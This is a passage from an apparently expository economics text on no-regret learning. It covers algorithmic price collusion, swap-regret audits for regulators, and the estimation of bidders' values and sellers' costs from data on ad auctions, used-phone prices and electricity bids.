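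A similar error affects UCB, which tests each action until it has good evidence that another is better. UCB has a proven guarantee when demand is a series of independent draws. Hansen, Misra and Pai found in 2021 that competing sellers who use it can end up experimenting with prices at the same time. If two sellers cut prices together, neither gains many customers, so each seller's demand seems less sensitive to its own price than it is.

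### What separates these rules from competitive ones

Asker and colleagues varied the data the programs received, what they stored and the weight they gave to future profits. The table gives the median price at which the programs settled when the cost was 2 and the monopoly price was 10.

| Feedback after each round | Remembers last prices | Weight on next round's profit | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
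| Own profit only | No | 0 | 8.34 |
| Own profit only | Yes | 0 | 8.75 |
| Own profit only | Yes | 0.95 | 10.00 |
| Profit at every price | No | 0 | 2.13 |
| Profit at every price | Yes | 0.95 | 6.25 |

Full feedback leads to competitive prices only if the programs ignore the future. Patient programs with memory also estimate how today's price affects tomorrow's profit, and full feedback does not show how the rival would have reacted to a price nobody charged. For patient programs, adding a third firm lowers the median from 6.25 to 3.34 with full feedback, but only from 10 to 9.17 when they see only their own profit. When impatient programs see only their own profit, five firms are enough to lower the median to the competitive level.

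A program that sees only its own profit can still reach competitive prices if it keeps all of its estimates up to date. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling disappears if the program updates its estimates for every price at the same speed, and that such programs learn to avoid any price that always earns less than another. Full feedback makes equal speeds possible, and Exp3 achieves them on average because it updates a rarely used price less often but by a larger amount.

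Exp3 and exponential weights are mean-based. Hartline and colleagues report that Martin Bichler and co-authors proved in 2024 that mean-based rules converge to the Nash equilibrium in some models of price competition. The proof extends the one for first-price auctions, except that the programs first drop the highest prices instead of the lowest bids.

*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion: Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall* (2024) shows that simple Q-learning programs without memory reach the competitive prices of the Nash equilibrium in the long run if they never stop experimenting and choose all prices equally often when they experiment. This may explain why the memoryless programs of Calvano and colleagues, which experimented for hundreds of thousands of rounds, came much closer to competitive prices than those of Asker and colleagues.

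Low regret in the ordinary sense does not fully rule out high prices. Prices are high in some coarse correlated equilibria, and a seller who commits to a simple fixed strategy can sometimes push a no-regret rival's price above the competitive level.

### Swap regret as a test of competitive conduct

Antitrust law mainly targets explicit agreements, and two programs that learn separately have not made one. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes judging sellers by their results instead, counting a seller as competitive if its swap regret vanishes.

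If two of the sellers above both charge 8.34, each earns 3.17 per round. Either seller would have earned 6.24 by charging 8.24 instead, so its swap regret is about 3.07. The prospect of retaliation by the rival does not lower this figure, because regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed. This feature of regret protects customers here, though it made the routers in the queues short-sighted.

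A firm can meet the standard whatever its rivals do. Hartline considers a seller that commits to a high price and a rival whose best reply is a fairly high price. The rival meets the standard and the first seller does not, although both gain. The first seller may have planned this or picked a high price without thinking, and the standard does not distinguish between these cases.

The standard also allows sellers to use private information. Two hotels that both know about a local concert will raise their prices in the same week without any agreement. Nash equilibrium without private information would rule this out because it requires independent choices. Swap regret measures only whether each hotel could have earned more by charging a different price in the weeks when it charged the higher price, and in the weeks when it charged the lower one.

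The audit uses sales records and does not require the source code:

1. In each round the seller records its price, its sales and the probability with which its software would have chosen each price.
2. The auditor estimates what the other prices would have earned, correcting for how rarely the seller charged them, as Exp3 does.
3. For every cost the seller might plausibly have, the auditor calculates the swap regret.
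4. The auditor takes the lowest of these figures, and fails the seller if even that is too high.

A seller whose software rarely tries some prices may not have enough data to prove that it did not collude. Hartline, Long and Zhang therefore require that any low-regret algorithm can collect the missing data by pricing at random slightly more often, with a small increase in regret and time.

With k prices, a highest price of p, a least probability a of charging any price, a target regret r and a failure probability d, the number of rounds needed is of order

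(k p/(a r))² ln(k/d).

With probability 1 - d, the test then passes sellers whose regret is at most r and fails those whose regret exceeds 2r. The lowest probability with which a seller charges any price matters so much because estimates for rarely used prices are very noisy.

Suppose one customer arrives each round and buys from seller 1 with probability 0.5 - 0.5p₁ + 0.25p₂, and from seller 2 with the same probability with the two prices swapped. Units cost nothing to make, and the sellers choose among ten prices from 0.1 to 1. The competitive price is about 0.67, and a cartel would charge 1. In the cartel, each seller earns 0.25 per round but could have earned 0.28 by charging 0.7, so its swap regret is 0.03. To detect the cartel, the auditor needs 2r to be below 0.03, which holds if r is 0.01, for example.

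If the sellers charge every price at least 1 percent of the time and d is 0.05, the formula gives (10/(0.01 × 0.01))² × ln 200, or about 53 billion rounds, leaving out the constant. A seller who changed its price every second would need about 1,700 years. If the sellers charge every price at least 5 percent of the time, the number falls to about 2 billion rounds. But that much random pricing would lose money, adding about 0.024 to a seller's regret against a rival charging 0.7, so an honest seller would fail the test. The bound covers the worst case, and an auditor might need much less data in practice. Still, it is far from a usable guarantee for a market where collusion raises prices this much but adds little to each seller's regret.

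*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) drops the earlier requirement that sellers give every price a positive probability, so the audit can cover more efficient algorithms. It leaves open whether the audit can work with a smaller sample.

### When the auditor does not know the costs

A high price may reflect high costs. In the example above, if each unit cost 0.5 to make, the competitive price would be 1, so the cartel's records would look the same as those of honest sellers with that cost. An auditor who could establish that costs were at most 0.25 would still find a regret of only 0.0075, which is too small for the test above to detect.

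*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* demonstrates this problem in simulations. Q-learning sellers settled on high prices, and a regulator who knew very little about their costs could not tell that the prices were above the competitive level. The paper suggests that courts could weigh the audit alongside other evidence. Even rough accounting data on costs would probably help an auditor more than many more rounds of prices.

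### Banning the exchange of information

Lawmakers have mostly taken a different approach. According to Hartline and colleagues, federal proposals and laws that California and New York enacted in 2025 try to stop pricing algorithms from communicating, even implicitly. Their July 2026 paper argues that learning itself makes such communication impossible to prevent.

They define an information-value-free equilibrium as a correlated equilibrium in which no player earns more than their best fixed action would have earned, so the recommendations are worth nothing to the players. Every Nash equilibrium meets this definition. In the rock-paper-scissors game with costly ties, the equilibrium in which a mediator avoids ties does not meet it. Each player averages 0, while any fixed move would average -2 against the same opposing moves, so the recommendations are worth 2 points to each player.

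A computer that knows the payoffs can find an information-value-free equilibrium quickly. For each guess of the players' best fixed actions, the remaining conditions form a linear program, so two sellers with ten prices each require at most 100 linear programs. But learners cannot always reach such an equilibrium. In the games where Hartline and colleagues show that a learner with vanishing swap regret stays away from every Nash equilibrium, it also stays away from every information-value-free equilibrium.

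Hartline and colleagues conclude that rules against all valuable implicit communication would also prohibit the learning that makes prices competitive. The theorem supports this for a rule that applies to every possible market. It supports this less strongly for ordinary price competition, because the proof uses specially constructed games, and because in the models that Bichler and co-authors studied, common learning rules reach the Nash equilibrium, where the exchanged information has no value.

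## Testing learning models against data

Economists who want to test whether bidders learn can see that an advertiser bid 60 cents for a click, but they can't tell whether that was a good bid without knowing what a click is worth to the advertiser. The auditor of pricing software had the same problem and had to allow for every plausible cost, because only the seller knew the true one.

Most empirical work infers bidders' values by assuming equilibrium. If every bid is a best reply to the others, the analyst can calculate each value from the bid, just as a bid of 0.30 in the sealed-bid auction implies a value of 0.60. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that bidders have low regret, and estimate each bidder's regret together with its value.

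### Values that fit the bids

Suppose an advertiser changed its bid many times during a week. An analyst who knows the rivals' bids and the auction rules can replay the auctions and work out what two fixed bids would have achieved.

| Bids | Clicks per 100 auctions | Cost per 100 auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 20 | $20 |
| Always the low bid | 12 | $8 |
| Always the high bid | 25 | $26 |

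Let v be the value of a click in dollars and r the bidder's regret in dollars per 100 auctions. The actual bids earned 20v - 20 and the low bid would have earned 12v - 8. The difference cannot exceed r, so

12 - 8v ≤ r.

The same comparison with the high bid gives

5v - 6 ≤ r.

With no regret, the first inequality requires a value of at least $1.50 and the second a value of at most $1.20, so no value fits. An analyst who assumed exact best replies would have to reject the model or attribute the mismatch to noise. With a regret of $2, any value between $1.25 and $1.60 fits. The smallest regret that fits is $0.92, with a value of $1.38. At that value the bidder earned $7.69, about 11 percent less than the $8.62 that either fixed bid would have earned.

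Each alternative bid rules out everything on one side of a straight line in the plane of values and regrets. The remaining value-regret pairs form a convex set, which Nekipelov and colleagues call the rationalizable set. They use the point in this set with the smallest relative regret as their estimate, so the inferred regret is a lower limit on the true one.

Dropping the equilibrium assumption loses little precision. Under mild conditions, the error in the estimated set shrinks like ((ln N)/N)^(1/3) with N sampled auctions, compared with N^(-1/3) for an earlier method that assumes equilibrium. With a million auctions, the error without the assumption is about 2.4 times as large, ignoring constants.

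Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose nine advertisers from the same industry who changed their bids up to several times an hour, and so probably used software. Each advertiser bid separately on each of its many listings. About 30 percent of the listings had an inferred regret of practically zero or less. Regret is negative when a bidder earns more by varying its bids than it would have with the best fixed bid. For the other listings, regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Bids averaged about 60 percent of the inferred value, and tended to be slightly further below it on listings with more regret.

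Nekipelov and colleagues think the advertisers whose listings had high regret were still learning. But the method assumes that a click's value stays fixed all week, and a change in value would also look like regret. Nobody could check the inferred values, since only the advertisers knew the true ones.

### Auctions with known values

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check estimates of players' values because they had assigned the values themselves. They recruited 120 people in groups of five to bid for advertising positions. Each session ran 25 minutes with one auction per second, 1,500 in all. A click was worth 21 to 45 coins, depending on the player, and the positions had click rates from 2 to 38 percent. Half the groups used a payment rule under which bidding one's true value is always optimal, and the other half used the rule common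 among search engines. Players could change their bids at any time but did not see the others' bids.

Bids never settled, and players changed them more often as the session went on, even when they knew their own value and truthful bidding was optimal. The positions still went to roughly the right players, and the groups reached 90 to 95 percent of the highest possible welfare.

In the second half of the sessions, players lost on average 10 to 20 percent compared with their best fixed bid. Those with the highest value lost less than 6 percent, and those with the lowest value lost more than half. Nisan and Noti had assigned the values at random, so differences in skill or education cannot explain the gap. They think players with low values disliked losing and kept overbidding. Some of the Bing listings with high regret may therefore belong to advertisers that rivals keep outranking rather than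 to beginners, though software is less likely than people to bid out of frustration.

Nisan and Noti then estimated the players' values from their bids, as if the values were unknown. When truthful bidding was optimal, the regret method had a typical error of 23.4 percent, the same as averaging each player's bids. Under the search engines' rule, its error was 25.5 percent, compared with 28.9 and 30.6 percent for two methods that assume equilibrium. Only the difference from the method with 30.6 percent error was statistically significant. That method assumes that all bids in an auction form an equilibrium for some set of values, which was true of 13 percent of the auctions.

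The regret method therefore did at least as well with a weaker assumption, and the same procedure worked for both payment rules. None of the methods estimated low values well, because players with low values bid as if their values were higher. Under the search engines' rule, the regret method overestimated the lowest value by about 37 percent on average.

Nisan and Noti's follow-up, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), improves on choosing the single value with the least regret by treating all values as possible and giving more weight to those that imply less regret. Hartline reports that the method's predictions beat those of classical models on several experimental data sets.

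Gali Noti and Vasilis Syrgkanis used regret to predict future bids in online advertising auctions in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020). Their methods compared favourably with both machine learning and equilibrium-based estimation, according to Lomys, Magnolfi and Roncoroni's *Estimation of Games under No Regret* (2021). Hartline adds that they also predicted behaviour better than classical econometric methods when the market changed, such as when the supply of advertising space changed. Predicting behaviour after such a change is harder than fitting past bids. The value of a click shouldn't depend on how many positions are for sale, so an estimated value remains useful after the supply changes. Equilibrium methods also estimate values, so their disadvantage probably comes from assuming that bidders adjust at once.

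### Sellers of used smartphones

These methods estimate how much regret bidders have. A later version of the 2021 paper, Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, instead takes the amount of regret from theory, using the proven convergence rates of no-regret rules. The aim is to recover sellers' costs from their prices:

1. Guess the average and the spread of a seller's costs.
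2. Use a proven rate to calculate how much regret the seller might still have after N rounds.
3. Check whether the observed frequencies of prices could come from a Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium in which regret stays within that allowance.
4. Keep the guess if they could, and repeat for a whole grid of guesses.

The surviving guesses form a region that contains the true costs with at least 95 percent probability. The method needs a lot of data because the allowance has to cover the worst possible sequence of events. Lomys and Magnolfi simulated two sellers who used regret matching to choose among five prices. The sellers' true costs averaged 3, with a standard deviation of 1. After 500,000 rounds, the method showed only that the standard deviation was at most 9.3. After four million, it put the average between 2.83 and 3.15 and the standard deviation between 0.83 and 1.61.

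They then measured the regret in 500 simulations of 100,000 rounds each. The measured regret was about a tenth of the worst-case expected regret and a hundredth of the allowance. With an allowance based on this measured regret, they located the true costs more precisely from 100,000 rounds than they had from millions of rounds before.

Lomys and Magnolfi collected daily prices from July to December 2023 on Swappa, a website where independent sellers offer used smartphones. They focused on the two largest sellers, each with more than 10,000 daily prices in the data. That is probably too few for the worst-case allowance, so they made the stronger assumptions that market conditions are stable and that sellers can work out what other prices would have earned. The allowance then shrinks like 1/N instead of N^(-1/2). The estimates changed little when they relaxed some of these assumptions.

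They estimate that a phone cost these sellers $56 to $91 less than the price on a large resale site. The average markup was $21 to $51, or about 4 to 10 percent of the average price. Gazelle, a company that buys phones and resells them itself, earned more on newer models. Its markup on one version of the iPhone 13 was $82 to $136, compared with $29 to $69 for the two Swappa sellers. The markup ranges overlap for an iPhone 11. The figures for Gazelle depend on an industry estimate that shipping and repairs add 10 to 30 percent to what it pays for a phone.

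This study assumes low regret and does not test it against the data. If the sellers had learned to keep prices high together, the method would overestimate their costs and underestimate their markups. Lomys and Magnolfi recommend the method for markets with many independent sellers, where collusion is less likely.

### Forty rounds in the electricity market

Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017), in *Just starting out*, followed six years of bids by electricity firms in a British market that was new to them. The grid operator pays power stations to stand ready to adjust their output, because supply and demand must balance from second to second. Until November 2005 it paid a fixed price for this service. After that, stations submitted a bid each month, and the operator paid each station it used the price that station had bid. Demand and the set of competitors changed little in the first three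 and a half years, so learning is the most likely reason for the changes in bids during that time.

The average price rose from £3.1 per megawatt-hour to £7.2 by early 2007, fell to £4.8 by May 2009 and then stayed between £4.3 and £5.1. In the first phase, firms seemed to experiment, copy one another or do nothing for months. Drax, the largest, hired a trader just for this market in 2006, and its revenue there more than tripled within a year. Its high bids drove the price to its peak. Two rivals then cut their bids sharply and took much of Drax's business.

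Doraszelski and colleagues compared several models of how firms chose their bids. In the learning models, firms predict rivals' bids from past bids, as in fictitious play, and the weight on recent months varies across models. In some versions, firms also re-estimate each month how strongly the operator responds to price, as in least-squares learning. In the Nash equilibrium model, firms know demand and predict rivals' bids correctly. The table gives the average error in the predicted price, in pounds per megawatt-hour.

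| Model | March 2007 to May 2009 | June 2009 to October 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to rivals' latest bids | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The same, while learning how the operator responds to price | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Best reply to all past bids, equally weighted | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.53 | 0.17 |

Learning models predict better while the market is adjusting, and equilibrium models do about as well once it has settled. The second model remained accurate, with an error of 0.31, even when it predicted the whole middle period from its own earlier predictions instead of the actual bids. The equilibrium model did worse even with up-to-date information.

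But none of these models covers the first phase, when firms were experimenting, and all of them predicted prices that were too low in the second phase. Models in which firms had to learn more features of demand at once made much worse predictions. Doraszelski and colleagues also estimated the firms' costs by assuming that bids were optimal on average in the last phase, which helps the equilibrium model fit that phase.

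Most of the ten largest firms bid 15 to 20 percent away from the best bid each month, but this cost them only between 0.5 and 8.2 percent of their profits over the six years. Such small losses gave them little reason to adjust quickly, and Doraszelski and colleagues suggest that this may have delayed the market's settling.

### Telling learning rules apart

Low regret is weak evidence of which rule a player uses. Lomys and colleagues point out that simple heuristics, calibrated forecasting, sophisticated algorithms and equilibrium play can all achieve it. The Bing listings with almost no regret are therefore equally consistent with equilibrium and with learning. High regret is more informative because it is evidence against both equilibrium and successful learning. Even the electricity study, which compares specific rules, could not determine how fast firms forget. Counting each month's bids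 anywhere from 0 to 60 percent as much as the following month's made very little difference to the fit.

Laboratory experiments give a better chance of identifying the learning rule people use, because the experimenter controls the payoffs and sees every choice. In 1998 Ido Erev and Alvin Roth found that a reinforcement rule with one parameter predicted how people played in experiments better than equilibrium did. Under reinforcement, people become more likely to repeat an action the more it has earned them, and they ignore what other actions would have earned. In 1999 Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined reinforcement with learning about opponents in a model called experience-weighted attraction, which gives partial weight to what other actions would have earned.

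Suppose a shop charges 9 dollars and earns 40, when a price of 8 dollars would have earned 60. Pure reinforcement adds 40 to the score of the higher price and nothing to the score of the lower one. A rule based on beliefs adds 40 and 60. Camerer and Ho's model adds 40 and some fraction of 60, so it favours the lower price if the fraction is above two thirds. Rounds like this can distinguish the rules, but in many rounds the rules agree, because an action that would have earned a lot usually does so when somebody tries it. Doraszelski and colleagues, citing Timothy Salmon's 2001 evaluation of these methods, describe a growing consensus that reinforcement and belief-based learning are hard to tell apart in practice.

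Measuring regret also requires payoffs for bids that nobody made. A search engine can find them by replaying its auctions, and an experimenter can calculate them exactly. Lomys and Magnolfi had to estimate them from how often phones sold at each combination of five price levels and five levels of competing prices. The electricity study needed a statistical model of how the operator divided its demand among 72 generating units. Errors in these estimates can create the appearance of regret or hide real regret. If the high bid in the advertiser's example would have cost $29 instead of $26, any value between $1.50 and $1.80 would imply no regret. Analysts who see only the payoffs of the bids made also need to know how often the bidder tried each alternative, as in the audit of pricing algorithms.

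### What people say they expect

Surveys ask people for their forecasts, so researchers do not have to infer beliefs from behaviour. For models of learning, the most relevant forecasts are of prices, but Moll notes that recent theories of expectations have mostly concerned exogenous shocks.

Disagreement between households is evidence against rational expectations and also against the simplest learning models, because people who all average the same past prices in the same way would agree. Learning can produce disagreement if people draw on different stretches of history. Suppose inflation was 2 percent for 40 years and then 6 percent for five. Someone who averages all 45 years expects about 2.4 percent, while someone who averages the last ten expects 4 percent. A single survey cannot distinguish this explanation from others, such as inattention to the news. Repeated surveys of the same people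 are more useful because they record how each person's forecast changes when new data arrive.

A modeller could also skip the learning rule and put the surveyed forecasts directly into a model, which economists call temporary equilibrium. However, forecasts fixed in this way are open to Lucas's critique.

### Faster than the bounds, slower than equilibrium

Regret seems to fall much faster than worst-case bounds suggest. After 1,500 auctions with 60 possible bids, the Exp3 bound for players who see only their own payoffs still exceeds the full payoff range, so it guarantees nothing. Nisan and Noti's players were losing 10 to 20 percent by then. In the electricity market, the best bid for each month earns at least as much as any fixed bid, so the ten largest firms had a regret of at most 8.2 percent of their profits after 72 rounds. With ten possible bids and full feedback, the bound for exponential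 weights would be 36 percent of the payoff range. The simulated smartphone sellers also did about ten times better than the worst case. The bounds allow for opponents who try to mislead the learner, while real rivals are mostly trying to earn money. Real bidders also know that similar bids lead to similar results, so they learn about more than one bid from each round.

Bids can keep changing even when regret is low. The players in the laboratory were still changing their bids after 1,500 auctions, and the electricity market took three and a half to four years to settle. Doraszelski and colleagues cite a similar case, the American market in emission permits created by a 1990 law, which economists judged reasonably efficient within four years. Four years of monthly bids is fewer than 50 rounds, which is quick by the standards of the theory but slow for a government that wants to know what a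 new market will do. This evidence comes from markets with frequent feedback, so it does not test the much slower learning that Christiano and colleagues predict for inflation after an unfamiliar shock, which households may see only a few times in their lives.
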